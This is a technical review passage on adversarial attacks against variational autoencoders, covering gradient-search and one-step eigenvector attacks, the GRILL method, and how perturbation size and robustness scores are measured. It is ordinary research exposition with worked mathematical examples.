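A targeted attack doesn't usually need a random start, because the original image's code differs from the target's and the gradient gives a useful direction. In an untargeted attack on the output, the gradient is zero at the original image, as it is in an untargeted latent attack. If the attacker draws fresh noise for the code at each step, the gradient there may not be exactly zero, but it reflects the noise rather than a useful direction.

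### Several starts, several answers

Different random starts lead to different perturbations partly because, in the first-order approximation, ‖Jη‖² has the same value for η and −η. At least two opposite perturbations are then equally good, and which one the search reaches depends on where it starts. The real encoder isn't linear, so the two can damage the reconstruction to different degrees. The objective may also have many separate peaks.

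Kuzina and colleagues ran six untargeted attacks from different starting points on each of 50 images in 2021, and ten on each of 50 images in 2022. The 2021 paper averaged its measures over all attacked images, which shows how a typical attempt turns out. A real attacker would keep the most damaging attempt, so averaging over restarts can make a VAE look much safer than it is. For example, if each start had an independent 30 percent chance of success, the average success rate would be 30 percent, but at least one of ten starts would succeed 97 percent of the time.

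### Penalties instead of a radius

Early attacks that used a penalty instead of a radius had objectives like this one, for a targeted latent attack:

minimise D( q(z | x + η), q(z | t) ) + C‖η‖, keeping every pixel of x + η within its valid range

A larger constant C favours smaller perturbations. Without a radius, no projection is needed, so researchers could use general-purpose optimisers. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues chose L-BFGS-B, which estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients and uses it to choose better steps. The final B stands for bounds, because the method keeps every pixel within its limits throughout the search.

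Kos and colleagues ran Adam for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1. Adam keeps running averages of each pixel's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A pixel with consistent gradients therefore moves by about the learning rate at every step, whether those gradients are large or small. Adam can also keep the perturbation within a fixed radius if a projection follows each step.

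A penalty works for targeted attacks because the search has a natural stopping point when the code matches the target's. Kos and colleagues found that a penalty usually failed for an untargeted latent attack. The distance between two codes can always grow, so the objective has no limit and the search doesn't produce a reasonable image.

Adjusting the constant C may not help. In the first-order approximation with squared norms, the attacker minimises C‖η‖² − ‖Jη‖². If C is greater than s², where s is the encoder's largest stretch factor, the best perturbation is zero. If C is less than s², the objective keeps improving as η grows, until the pixel limits or the encoder's curvature stop it. No value of C selects a moderate perturbation, so an untargeted attack needs a radius or some other limit on the perturbation's size.

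### Dealing with random codes

Randomly sampling the code complicates any objective that uses the decoded image. Latent attacks avoid this problem because the formulas for D use the encoder's means and standard deviations directly.

For an output attack, the simplest solution is to decode the mean and ignore the noise. Kos and colleagues did this for their main results, then tested the finished attacks with one random code and with 50. The visible change was small in most examples, and the attack generally still succeeded. We would expect this if the encoder's noise is small compared with the distance the attack moves the code. The result may not hold for a beta-VAE with much more noise, or for an attack that only just reaches its target.

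The alternative is to attack the random model and average over its noise. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues ran 128 copies of each attack in parallel and averaged the resulting distortions. An attacker could also average the gradients from many random codes at each step. With 128 codes, this would reduce the gradient noise by a factor of about 11. If the attacker fixed one draw of the noise for the whole search, the perturbation might work only for that draw, so the final test should always use new draws.

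### When the gradient vanishes

A search may also fail because the gradient carries too little information. The attack then runs to the end but barely changes the reconstruction, just as it would if the model were robust.

Increasing the radius r is a useful check on the search. If r is large enough to allow η = t − x, the attacker can replace the input with the target image, so a targeted attack that still fails has a faulty search. Other warning signs are damage that keeps rising with more steps or restarts, and a different objective that causes much more damage at the same radius.

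Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2025), in *ALMA*, since retitled *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, trace such failures to badly conditioned layers. Write f for the whole model and J₁ to Jₙ for the Jacobians of its n layers at the perturbed image. The gradient of the squared change in the output is:

2 J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … Jₙᵀ ( f(x + η) − f(x) )

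The gradient passes backwards through every layer, and a layer with singular values near zero can wipe out part of it. A layer's condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. A layer with a high condition number could both amplify some perturbations and block the gradients that an attacker would use to find them.

However, poor conditioning alone can't hide an attack from gradient steps. In a purely linear network, gradient steps from a random start turn towards the direction the network stretches most, no matter how small the other singular values are. An attack can stay hidden only if the model's derivatives change within the radius, so that the model looks flat near the original image but not further away.

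The remedy is to reward changes in the intermediate layers as well. The later version of the method, GRILL, maximises a product:

(change in the output) × (sum of the changes after each intermediate layer)

If the two factors are A and B, the gradient of their product is A∇B + B∇A, so the first term still gives the search a direction when the output's gradient ∇A vanishes. The product also balances the scales of the two factors, because maximising AB is equivalent to maximising log A + log B. For example, if A is 0.001 with a gradient of 0.0001, and B is 10 with a gradient of 1, A would have almost no influence in a plain sum, but both count equally in the product because each gradient is a tenth of the corresponding value.

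The 2025 version also gave less weight to layers with high condition numbers. It included a lemma that, when the decoder is badly conditioned, the perturbation that maximises a similar product damages the output at least as much as the one that maximises the output change alone. Taken literally, the first perturbation can't do more damage than the second, which already does the most damage of any allowed perturbation. The lemma makes sense only as a claim about what a search finds in practice, so the evidence for the method is its experiments.

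Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested GRILL on five autoencoders. The TC-VAE is a VAE with a penalty on dependence between code coordinates, the NVAE is a deep VAE with many layers of codes, and the DiffAE uses a diffusion model as its decoder. The masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Each attack used Adam to search for one universal perturbation, a single pattern to add to every image, with a small random start and an L-infinity radius. They compared GRILL with the strongest of the standard attacks by measuring the L2 change in the output over 2,000 images. They also ran a second set of attacks against the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo correction, the defence described earlier.

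| Model | Poor conditioning | Extra damage, no defence | Extra damage, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE | mild | about none | up to 78% |
| TC-VAE | mild | up to 13% | up to 35% |
| Masked autoencoder | mild | about none | none |
| DiffAE | severe in the last encoder layer | 14–16% | up to 15% |
| NVAE | severe in many layers | 38–57% | up to 102% |

Without a defence, GRILL's gains tend to be larger where the conditioning is worse, as the explanation predicts. The TC-VAE fits this pattern less well, because GRILL helped even though the conditioning was only mildly poor. This suggests that GRILL does more than restore lost gradients. The group estimated conditioning from the layers' weights, which don't depend on the input, so the estimate misses changes in sensitivity between inputs that could keep a gradient-based search from finding an attack.

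In further experiments, removing the factor A and keeping only the sum of layer changes weakened the attack, especially on the NVAE. Using more of the intermediate layers, from 30 percent up to all, strengthened it. On the NVAE and DiffAE, GRILL needed the same number of operations per step as the standard latent attack, so the extra damage there doesn't come from more computation per step.

The group also plotted the gradients during the search. Those of the standard attacks clustered near zero, while GRILL's were larger and more spread out. The difference in size is weak evidence, because multiplying any objective by 1,000 makes its gradients 1,000 times larger without improving the attack, and Adam largely cancels such differences. GRILL's gradients also had lower kurtosis, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate. This is better evidence because rescaling doesn't affect kurtosis.

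GRILL's measured gains are for universal perturbations. For perturbations designed for a single image, which most other studies use, the evidence consists of example pictures from the NVAE and DiffAE. The group also left out output attacks on those two models because decoding was too slow, so GRILL was compared only with latent attacks there, which it beat. GRILL requires continuous codes and doesn't extend directly to models that choose codes from a fixed list.

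These results give little reason to think that standard attacks miss much on an ordinary, undefended beta-VAE, at least for universal perturbations. The larger gains on the NVAE and on defended models suggest that a failed standard attack is much weaker evidence of robustness for those models. The difference is clearest on the beta-VAE, where GRILL gained almost nothing without the defence but up to 78 percent with it.

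## The one-step attack along the encoder's most sensitive direction

In the linear approximation, an untargeted search on the latent code gradually turns the perturbation towards the direction that the encoder stretches most. Instead of searching, Khan and Storkey calculate this direction from the encoder's derivatives and move the image along it in a single step. The method first appeared in their 2022 workshop paper, *Adversarial robustness of β-VAE through the lens of local geometry*. Their 2023 paper added tests on photographs of faces and a version that takes the decoder into account.

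### A matrix that measures sensitivity

Take the mean of the code first. A small perturbation η changes it by about Jμη, where Jμ is the Jacobian of the mean, with one row per code coordinate and one column per pixel. The squared distance that the mean moves is then

‖Jμη‖² = ηᵀ JμᵀJμ η

The matrix JμᵀJμ has one row and one column per pixel. Each diagonal entry is the squared distance the code moves per unit of change in that pixel alone. Each off-diagonal entry measures how much the effects of two pixels reinforce or cancel each other.

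The encoder also outputs standard deviations, and the code is z = μ + σε. If the original and the perturbed image share the same noise ε, the code changes by (Jμ + εJσ)η, where Jσ is the Jacobian of the standard deviations and ε now stands for a diagonal matrix holding the noise. Squaring this gives the matrix

JμᵀJμ + JμᵀεJσ + JσᵀεJμ + Jσᵀε²Jσ

The noise averages to zero, so the two middle terms vanish on average. Its variance is 1, so ε² averages to the identity matrix. This leaves

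G = JμᵀJμ + JσᵀJσ

The pullback metric G expresses distances between codes in terms of changes to the pixels, so ηᵀGη is the average squared distance the code moves when the image changes by η.

The two codes share the same noise because separate draws would give a nonzero distance even at η = 0, when the image is unaltered. With shared noise, ηᵀGη is the small-perturbation form of the squared Wasserstein distance from the previous section and, like that distance, doesn't divide by the encoder's variance.

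Kuzina and colleagues reached nearly the same objective in 2021, with JμᵀJμ in place of G. Khan and Storkey object that this leaves out the encoder's uncertainty, but they don't compare the two versions. The uncertainty term may matter little for an attack, since Camuto and colleagues attributed most of the damage to changes in the mean.

Zhao and colleagues had already attacked classifiers along the top eigenvector of a similar matrix in 2019, as Tron (2022) recounts. Their matrix measured changes in the predicted class probabilities with the Fisher information metric, to which the KL divergence reduces for very small changes. For a VAE's encoder, this metric would divide each latent coordinate's contribution by its variance.

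### The best direction of a fixed length

The attacker now wants to maximise ηᵀGη over all perturbations with L2 norm r. A Lagrange multiplier λ combines the objective and the constraint:

ηᵀGη − λ(‖η‖² − r²)

Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives 2Gη − 2λη = 0, or

Gη = λη

So the best perturbation must be an eigenvector of G, a direction that G scales without turning, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by ηᵀ gives ηᵀGη = λr². The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue λ₁ therefore moves the code furthest, by r√λ₁.

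The Lagrange multiplier method only finds candidates, but we can show that this one is the maximum. Because G is symmetric, its eigenvectors can serve as perpendicular axes. If the perturbation has components c₁, c₂, … along these axes, the squares of the components add up to r², and the squared distance the code moves is λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … . This sum is largest when the whole perturbation lies along the axis with the largest eigenvalue.

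Suppose an image has only three pixels and G is diagonal with entries 16, 0.5 and 0. A perturbation of length 0.1 has these effects:

- on the first pixel alone, it moves the code by 0.1 × √16 = 0.4
- on the second pixel alone, it moves the code by 0.1 × √0.5, or about 0.07
- on the third pixel alone, it doesn't move the code at all, to first order
- split evenly between the first two pixels, it moves the code by about 0.29

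The attacker should therefore put the whole perturbation on the first pixel. For a real image, the top eigenvector usually spreads over many pixels, but the calculation is the same.

The result applies to any network with several outputs. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) uses it for networks that predict brain responses to pictures. It contrasts this with an attack on a single output, where the best direction is the gradient of that output.

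The exact solution also helps interpret the restarts that Kuzina and colleagues used in 2021. Unless the largest eigenvalues are equal, their linear objective has only two best solutions, the top eigenvector and its opposite, and no other local maxima where a search could get stuck. If the six runs per image found more than these two solutions, some runs probably stopped early, or limits on the pixel values changed the problem.

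### Why random noise does so little

Khan and Storkey used codes of 32 numbers for images of 784 pixels. Each of the two Jacobians then has 32 rows, so G has rank at most 64. At least 720 independent directions of pixel change have no effect on the code to first order.

This contradicts both versions of the paper, which describe G as positive definite, meaning that every change to the image would move the code. G is only positive semidefinite, so two different images can be at distance zero from each other. Khan (2023), in *Geometry for Deep Representation Learning*, describes the determinant of G as the change in volume between pixel space and latent space, but this determinant is always zero over all 784 pixels. G could be positive definite on a surface of images with at most 64 dimensions, but an attacker has no reason to keep the perturbation on that surface. Tron's *Adversarial Attacks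 on Neural Networks Through Canonical Riemannian Foliations* treats the classifier's version of the matrix as degenerate from the start. The attack works either way, because a semidefinite matrix also has a top eigenvector.

The trace of G, the sum of its diagonal entries, gives the effect of random noise. In a random perturbation of length r over N pixels, each pixel has an average squared change of r²/N, and the changes in different pixels are uncorrelated. The average squared move of the code is therefore

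r² · trace(G) / N

In the three-pixel example this is 0.01 × 16.5 / 3 = 0.055, so a typical random perturbation of length 0.1 moves the code by about 0.23. A perturbation of the same length along the most sensitive direction moves it by 0.4, only 1.7 times as far, because with so few pixels random noise often points close to that direction.

The gap widens with the number of pixels. The trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues, so the best direction beats a typical random one by a factor of

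√( N · λ₁ / trace(G) )

With at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, the trace lies between λ₁ and 64λ₁. For a 784-pixel image, the factor therefore ranges from 3.5, when all 64 eigenvalues are equal, to 28, when one direction accounts for all the sensitivity. For a 64-by-64 colour image (12,288 numbers) and a code of 128 numbers, it ranges from about 7 to 111. An encoder can therefore look stable under random noise and still be easy to attack.

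*JIVE* (2026) reports the same effect in image generators. Random perturbations generally failed to change the final image meaningfully, because most of their energy was in directions with small stretch factors. In two distilled models (generators trained to imitate slower ones), the stretch factors dropped rapidly after the largest. These perturbations acted inside a generator rather than on an encoder's input pixels, but the same argument from the trace applies.

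### What a single step costs

An attacker can find the top eigenvector of G without building the full 784 by 784 matrix. Stacking Jμ on top of Jσ gives a matrix A with 64 rows and 784 columns, and G = AᵀA. The 64 by 64 matrix AAᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as G. If u is the top eigenvector of AAᵀ, with length 1, then Aᵀu/√λ₁ is the top eigenvector of G.

Calculating A exactly takes 64 backward passes through the encoder, one for each output, which is about as much work as the 50-step searches in the previous section. "One-step" therefore refers only to the change to the picture. A method that needs less computation starts with random noise, then repeatedly multiplies it by G and rescales it. This turns the noise towards the top eigenvector, as a gradient search does. This is why Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues say that most attacks on autoencoders already exploit the directions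 with large singular values, without calculating them.

### The demonstration on digits, clothes and faces

Khan and Storkey trained one ordinary VAE (beta = 1) on MNIST and another on Fashion-MNIST. The encoder had four fully connected layers of 256, 256, 512 and 32 units, followed by separate linear maps for the mean and the standard deviation. The decoder mirrored this design. For each test picture, they computed G and moved the picture along its top eigenvector, using two step sizes.

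The step sizes were 0.5233 and 0.7443 according to the captions, but the smaller one appears as 0.5223 in the running text. One of the two values is a misprint, which makes no practical difference. The altered pictures looked like the originals, but their reconstructions differed clearly from the originals with the smaller step and were much worse with the larger one.

The 2023 paper repeats the demonstration on CelebA, with a convolutional encoder and a code of 128 numbers. The faces again looked much the same before and after the attack, but their reconstructions changed.

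These pictures show that a single step can be enough, but not how often, because the demonstration doesn't report a success rate or the norms of the perturbations. It also doesn't compare the attack with a random perturbation of the same length on the same model. The trace argument implies that the random perturbation would do much less, and the comparison would have tested this at step sizes where the linear approximation may no longer hold.

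### Equal step sizes are not equal perturbations

The papers print the attacked image as

x + δλη

where δ is the step size and η is the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. If η has length 1, the perturbation has length δλ rather than δ. Two images attacked with the same step size then receive perturbations of different lengths whenever their eigenvalues differ.

In the three-pixel example, a step size of 0.5233 would change the first pixel by 8.4 and the second by 0.26. The first change would move the code by a predicted 33.5, and the second by 0.19. The first move is 181 times as large as the second, although the encoder is only 5.7 times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second.

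The same problem affects comparisons between models. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 16 in one model and 1 in another. For perturbations of equal length, the first model's code moves 4 times as far. For equal step sizes in the printed formula, it moves 64 times as far, because its perturbation is also 16 times as long. Khan and Storkey found that the same step size moved the code much further when beta was small. If they used the printed formula, part of that difference comes from larger changes to the pictures. Their plots of error against step size, discussed in the next section, have the same weakness.

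The pictures hint at which formula produced them. An L2 norm of 8.4 is equivalent to shifting every pixel of a digit by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which anyone would notice. If the perturbation had length δ instead, the two steps would be equivalent to shifts of 0.019 and 0.027, which would be nearly invisible. So either the eigenvalues were fairly small or the program left out the factor λ. Anyone reproducing the figures should check this in the released code. Comparisons between models should use an η of length 1 multiplied by a stated radius.

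### A success condition that is too easy to meet

To decide how large a step to take, the 2023 paper asks for a step that satisfies

‖x − x̂c‖ > ‖x − x̂‖

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of the original image x, and x̂c is the reconstruction of the attacked image. An attack counts as successful if it increases the error at all, so an increase from 4.00 to 4.01 is a success even though nobody could see the difference.

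About half of all very small random perturbations would count as successful attacks under this test. To first order, a small perturbation η and its opposite −η change the error by opposite amounts, so one of them increases it unless both changes are zero. If the decoder receives a noisy code, a second reconstruction of the unaltered image could also pass.

The 2022 version was better in that it based the step size on the distance between the two reconstructions, ‖x̂ − x̂c‖, which leaves out the detail that the VAE loses anyway. But it still had no threshold for how large that distance had to be for the attack to count as a success.

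### Limits of the linear solution

The top eigenvector is optimal only in the linear approximation, which is accurate for very small steps, so it can be a poor direction for larger ones.

For example, suppose an input change of size t moves the code by tanh(10t) in one direction and by t + 20t² in another. The tanh function, which Khan and Storkey used in their encoders, levels off at 1. At t = 0 the slopes are 10 and 1, so the eigenvector attack uses the tanh direction. This is the better choice at t = 0.05, where it moves the code by 0.46 and the other direction moves it by 0.10. At t = 0.5, however, the tanh direction moves the code by only 1, while the other moves it by 5.5.

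The attacker can check the step by comparing how far the code moves with the predicted distance, √λ₁ times the length of the perturbation. If the distances differ, the attacker can take a shorter step, recalculate G and step again, but this soon becomes an ordinary multi-step search. As a compromise for classifiers, Tron proposes a two-step attack that uses the curvature of the pullback geometry to correct the direction of the first step.

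Even for very small steps, the eigenvector is optimal only when the perturbation is limited by its L2 norm alone. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1, the best perturbation is usually different. Suppose the code has one coordinate, and a unit change in each of three pixels moves it by 3, 1 and 1 respectively. The eigenvector is proportional to (3, 1, 1). Scaled to fit the limit, it becomes (0.1, 0.033, 0.033) and moves the code by 0.37, while changing every pixel by 0.1 moves it by 0.5. Khan and Storkey leave norms other than L2 to future work.

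The derivation also doesn't keep pixel values in their valid range. On MNIST, a step along the eigenvector would usually darken some pixels that are already black. Clipping removes this part of the perturbation, and the rest may no longer point in the most sensitive direction. Clipping the opposite perturbation, −η, removes a different part, so −η can work better or worse than η, and an attacker should try both.

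Targeted attacks need a different calculation, which the papers don't include. In the linear approximation, the attacker would look for the shortest η that moves the code to the target's code. The required length depends on the direction of the target. To move the code by 2, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.5 in a direction the encoder stretches by 4, but 2.8 in a direction it stretches by 0.7. A single linear step is least reliable for long perturbations like the second.

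### When a large move of the code leaves the picture intact

G gives every coordinate of the code equal weight, although the decoder does not use some of them. *The Polarised Regime of Variational Autoencoders* (Bonheme, 2023) calls these the passive variables.

It's unclear how often the top eigenvector mainly moves latent coordinates that the decoder ignores. The KL term pulls the mean of each ignored coordinate towards 0 and its standard deviation towards 1 for every training image, so these coordinates should barely change when one realistic image is turned into another. But training constrains the encoder's response to unrealistic changes much less, and an attacker can make such changes. Coordinates that slightly influence the picture are probably a greater problem, because the encoder varies them from image to image.

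The decoder-weighted version in the supplement by Khan and Storkey addresses this problem. If Jg is the Jacobian of the decoder's output and Gz = JgᵀJg, their combined matrix is

JμᵀGzJμ + JσᵀGzJσ

When the decoder also outputs a standard deviation for each pixel, Gz gets a second term for it, as G did for the encoder.

The weighting can change the direction of the attack. Suppose one pixel moves the first code coordinate by 4 per unit, and another moves the second coordinate by 1 per unit. The decoder changes the picture by 0.1 per unit of the first coordinate and by 10 per unit of the second. The original G has diagonal entries 16 and 1, so the attacker changes the first pixel. A perturbation of length 0.1 then moves the code by 0.4 and changes the picture by 0.04. The combined matrix has diagonal entries 0.16 and 100, so the attacker changes the second pixel. A perturbation of the same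 length then moves the code by 0.1 and changes the picture by 1.

The second term of the printed formula wrongly uses the whole matrix Gz. Each coordinate of the code has independent noise, so only the diagonal entries of Gz should remain after averaging over the noise. For example, if the decoder's output is the sum of two code coordinates, and a perturbation raises one standard deviation by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, the printed term is zero, but the average squared change in the output is 0.02. The two versions agree when Gz is diagonal, as in the original attack, which uses the identity matrix in its place. The error may be small in practice if changes to the mean dominate.

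Khan and Storkey also attacked MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with the combined matrix, using the same two step sizes, and again showed altered reconstructions. They don't measure which version distorts the reconstructions more. Readers can't judge this from the pictures either, because the combined matrix had larger top eigenvalues, so under the printed formula the same step size would produce a larger perturbation.

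Results from other attacks suggest that, for some models, it matters whether the attack maximises the change in the code or in the output. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found that the strongest standard attack on the TC-VAE maximised the change in the output. Their attacks used universal perturbations found by a long search, so the result may not apply to a single step designed for one image.

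### Two scores from the same matrix

Khan and Storkey also use G to score a model's robustness without running an attack. They want the largest eigenvalue of G to be small and all its eigenvalues to be similar in size, so that the encoder isn't much more sensitive in one direction than in the others. They define one score for each property.

The spectral radius of G is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. G has no negative eigenvalues, so its spectral radius is its largest eigenvalue, λ₁. To first order, the square root of λ₁ is the furthest the code can move per unit of perturbation. If the spectral radius is 16, the code can move up to 4 times as far as the input. Halving the encoder's sensitivity divides the spectral radius by four.

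A low spectral radius is good only if the model still reconstructs its inputs well. An encoder that gives every image the same code has a spectral radius of zero, and no attack can change its code, but the decoder returns the same picture for every input. The spectral radius also depends on the scale of the code. If the encoder doubled its outputs and the decoder halved them before decoding, the reconstructions would be the same but the spectral radius would be four times as high. The prior in a VAE limits this rescaling but doesn't rule it out, so the spectral radius is most useful for comparing models with similar reconstruction quality and similar spreads of codes.

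For the evenness of the eigenvalues, Khan and Storkey use the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics:

S = −( λ₁ log λ₁ + λ₂ log λ₂ + … )

They take a high value to mean that the eigenvalues are uneven and a low value to mean that the model is robust. Khan repeats this interpretation in the thesis. But in physics the formula applies to matrices whose eigenvalues add up to 1. For those matrices the meaning is reversed, because the entropy is zero when one eigenvalue is 1 and the others are 0, and highest when all the eigenvalues are equal.

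The eigenvalues of G can have any sum, and the papers don't divide by it. Write T for this sum, which is the trace of G, and H for the entropy of the eigenvalues after dividing each by T. Then

S = T · H − T log T

So S mixes the size of the eigenvalues with their evenness. Here are four examples with three eigenvalues each, using natural logarithms:

| Eigenvalues | Spectral radius | S, as printed | H, after dividing by the sum |
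|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | −16.6 | 1.10 |
| 16, 0.5, 0 | 16 | −44.0 | 0.14 |

The top two rows have the same sum, but the even spectrum has higher entropy, contrary to the papers' interpretation. The bottom row has by far the largest eigenvalue and a very uneven spectrum, yet by the papers' rule it would be the most robust of the four because its entropy is the lowest.

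This means that the fall in entropy as beta rises is more likely to come from the eigenvalues shrinking than from their becoming more even, as Khan and Storkey suggest. For a fixed sum, greater evenness raises S, so it can't explain the fall. But when the eigenvalues are all below about 0.37, S falls towards zero as they get smaller, whatever their proportions. Smaller eigenvalues could still make the model more robust, but the spectral radius already measures this shrinkage. If the program did divide by the sum before taking the logarithm, a falling entropy would mean that the eigenvalues became less even.

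Dividing the eigenvalues by their sum would make the entropy a measure of evenness. Its maximum for the MNIST model is log 64, or 4.16, rather than log 784, because at most 64 eigenvalues are nonzero. The ratio λ₁/trace(G) is simpler and more directly relevant to attacks, because it determines how much further the best perturbation moves the code than random noise of the same length. Neither is enough to measure robustness, because both ignore the overall size of the eigenvalues. For example, the eigenvalues 4, 4 and 4 are perfectly even, but the encoder still moves the code by twice the length of any perturbation.

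## Setting the strength of the attack and checking that the input looks the same

The top eigenvector gives the attacker a direction but not a distance. Larger changes to the picture usually distort the reconstruction more, so anyone claiming that a VAE is easy to attack also needs to report how large the change was and whether a person would notice it. Researchers have controlled the size with a penalty constant, a hard radius or a step size.

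### Penalty, radius and step size

A constant C sets the penalty for each unit of the perturbation's length. The search enlarges the perturbation as long as each extra unit of length improves the attack objective by more than C. This suits an attacker who wants to attack one image with little distortion, because the perturbation's size adjusts to how hard that image is to attack.

A penalty on distortion is poorly suited to comparing attacks, because the effect of its constant depends on the units of the objective. Kos and colleagues set the constant to 0.001 for their classifier attack on MNIST and to 1 for their latent and output attacks. On SVHN they used 0.00001 and 10, and on faces they tried values from 0.1 to 0.75. A reader can't tell from these values which attack was stronger. The same constant can also mean different strengths on two models. If one model's codes are further apart,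 the distance to the target's code is larger, and the search will distort the input more to reduce it.

A hard radius gives every model the same limit, which is why *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* adopted one. But testing at a single radius can miss differences between models. Kuzina and colleagues (2022) attacked an ordinary VAE and a TC-VAE on MNIST and scored the similarity of the reconstructions, with 1 meaning identical. Both models scored 0.70 at an L-infinity radius of 0.1, but at 0.2 the VAE scored 0.36 and the TC-VAE 0.46. The radius can also change which attack looks best. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues, in their tests on models that describe pictures in words, showed example pictures only at small radii, where their method was clearly more damaging, and noted that standard attacks did comparable damage at larger radii.

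Step size takes the least computation to vary, because once the attacker has the direction, each further point on the curve takes only one run of the model. Two models are comparable only if the direction vector has length 1 in both, which Khan and Storkey's printed formula doesn't ensure. The direction also becomes less reliable as the step grows, so little damage at a large step may only mean that a different direction would have done more.

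### Converting between norms

For an image with N pixel values, the norms obey

L-infinity ≤ L2 ≤ √N × L-infinity

Dividing the L2 norm by √N gives the root-mean-square change, a kind of average change per pixel. For an image with N = 784 pixels, √N is 28. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, multiplying the result by 255 converts it to the grey levels of an ordinary image file.

| Stated size, 784 pixels | L2 norm | Root-mean-square change | Grey levels out of 255 |
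|---|---|---|---|
| L2 of 1 | 1 | 0.036 | 9 |
| L2 of 2.96 | 2.96 | about 0.105 | 27 |
| L-infinity of 0.1 | up to 2.8 | up to 0.1 | up to 26 |
| L-infinity of 0.2 | up to 5.6 | up to 0.2 | up to 51 |

The value 2.96 is the mean size of the latent attack by Kos and colleagues on MNIST.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the norm and the radius as parts of one specification. An L-infinity limit allows tiny changes to many pixels at once, and their effects can add up. Suppose a code coordinate rises by 1 for each unit of change in any of an image's 784 pixels. With a radius of 0.1, an attacker can raise the coordinate by 78.4 under the L-infinity norm but by only 2.8 under the L2 norm. A paper that gives a radius of 0.1 without the norm therefore leaves the strength of the attack uncertain by a factor of up to 28.

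The number of pixels also matters, because the same L2 norm spread over more values changes each one less. An L2 norm of 3 is a root-mean-square change of 27 grey levels on an MNIST digit, but only 7 on a 64 by 64 colour face, which has 12,288 values. The attacks on faces by Kos and colleagues had a mean L2 norm of 9.78, more than three times that of their digit attacks, but a smaller root-mean-square change (0.088 against 0.105, on a scale of 0 to 1).

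The pixel scale is another source of error. Many programs store pixels from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which makes a change of 0.1 half as large relative to the full range.

### Sweeping the penalty constant

Attacks on autoencoders have no clear threshold for success, so in 2016 Tabacof and colleagues tested a range of values for the constant C. They attacked each of 25 random pairs of original and target images with 100 values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 2⁻²⁰ (about a millionth) to 2²⁰ (about a million).

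The researchers plotted two distances for each attack. The horizontal axis was the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the L2 distance between the original and the target, so at 1 the perturbation was large enough to turn the original into the target. The vertical axis was the distance from the attacked reconstruction to the target, scaled so that 1 was the distance with no attack and 0 was the distance from the VAE's own reconstruction of the target.

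For each pair, the points fell along a nearly straight line that bent sharply and then went flat. At this bend, which the group called the hinge, the altered image had essentially the same code as the target, so adding more distortion did not improve the attack. The hinge came well before a distortion of 1. Its position measures resistance to the attack, and MNIST was much more resistant than SVHN by this measure.

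Part of that difference may come from the scaling. Two MNIST digits that differ in 100 pixels, each black in one and white in the other, are 10 apart in L2 norm. Two SVHN pictures whose brightness differs by 0.3 everywhere are 16.6 apart, regardless of which digits they show. After scaling, a perturbation with norm 3 becomes 0.30 for the MNIST pair and 0.18 for the SVHN pair.

The scaled distortion is also a poor guide to visibility. Blending 30 percent of the target into the original gives a distortion of exactly 0.3, and anyone would notice the faint second digit. This blend would be a useful baseline, since a targeted attack should bring the reconstruction closer to the target than a blend with the same distortion does.

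A wide sweep also spends most of its attacks at the two ends. Suppose the attack objective is K(1 − D/h)², where D is the norm of the perturbation, h is its norm at the hinge and K is the objective with no attack. Adding the penalty CD and minimising gives

D = h(1 − Ch/2K)

As C falls by a factor of nine, the perturbation grows from 10 to 90 percent of its size at the hinge. Only about 8 of the 100 constants fall in that range. Most of the others produce either almost no perturbation or nearly the full one, but the most useful trade-offs for an attacker probably lie in between. Tabacof and colleagues found some of these trade-offs by tuning the constant by hand. The reconstruction approached the target while the altered image still resembled the original.

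Later groups kept the range but used fewer values. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues used 50 constants from it, plus C = 0, on 20 pairs per dataset, and reduced each curve to an area score. For each code size they tested, Willetts and colleagues attacked 20 images with 50 constants each and treated the results as 1,000 trials. An average over such trials depends on the range of constants. Adding more large constants would add more attacks that barely change the picture, and every model would look more robust.

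### Sweeping the step size and the radius

Khan and Storkey (2023) varied the step size instead. They moved MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test images along each of the five most sensitive directions, using 40 step sizes from 0.01 to 10, each about 19 percent larger than the last. They measured the mean squared error between the original image and the attacked reconstruction for four values of beta. For the most sensitive direction, they also measured how far the code moved.

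Both quantities rose with the length of the step. When beta was small, all five directions produced large errors, which suggests that a defence against the top eigenvector alone would leave the attacker with other good options. When beta was larger, the attacker needed a longer step to raise the error noticeably.

If the direction vector had length 1 and the program left out the eigenvalue, these steps are L2 norms and correspond to changes from less than 0.1 to 91 grey levels per pixel. The first 27 steps would then have L2 norms of at most 1, but later steps soon produce obvious changes, so only the left part of the curves would be relevant to hidden attacks. If the program included the eigenvalue, the steps can't be converted this way.

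Kuzina and colleagues (2022) tried a range of L-infinity radii and compared each altered image with its original using MS-SSIM (multi-scale structural similarity), the score they also used for reconstructions. They chose radii of up to 0.2 for MNIST and 0.1 for CelebA because these kept the altered images similar to the originals. The similarity fell faster for faces than for digits, and a face altered with a radius of 0.2 was clearly noisy.

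This is a better basis than a round number, but the group set no minimum score, so another group could choose a different radius from the same curve. They also left the input scores out of their main comparison because they said the radius fixes them for all models, which is only approximately true. For example, brightening every pixel of a mid-grey picture by 0.1 has the same L-infinity and L2 norms as adding a checkerboard of plus and minus 0.1, but the first slightly changes the tone and the second adds an obvious pattern. The attack can find different patterns for different models, so each comparison should report how similar its attacked inputs are to the originals.

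### Checking the altered picture

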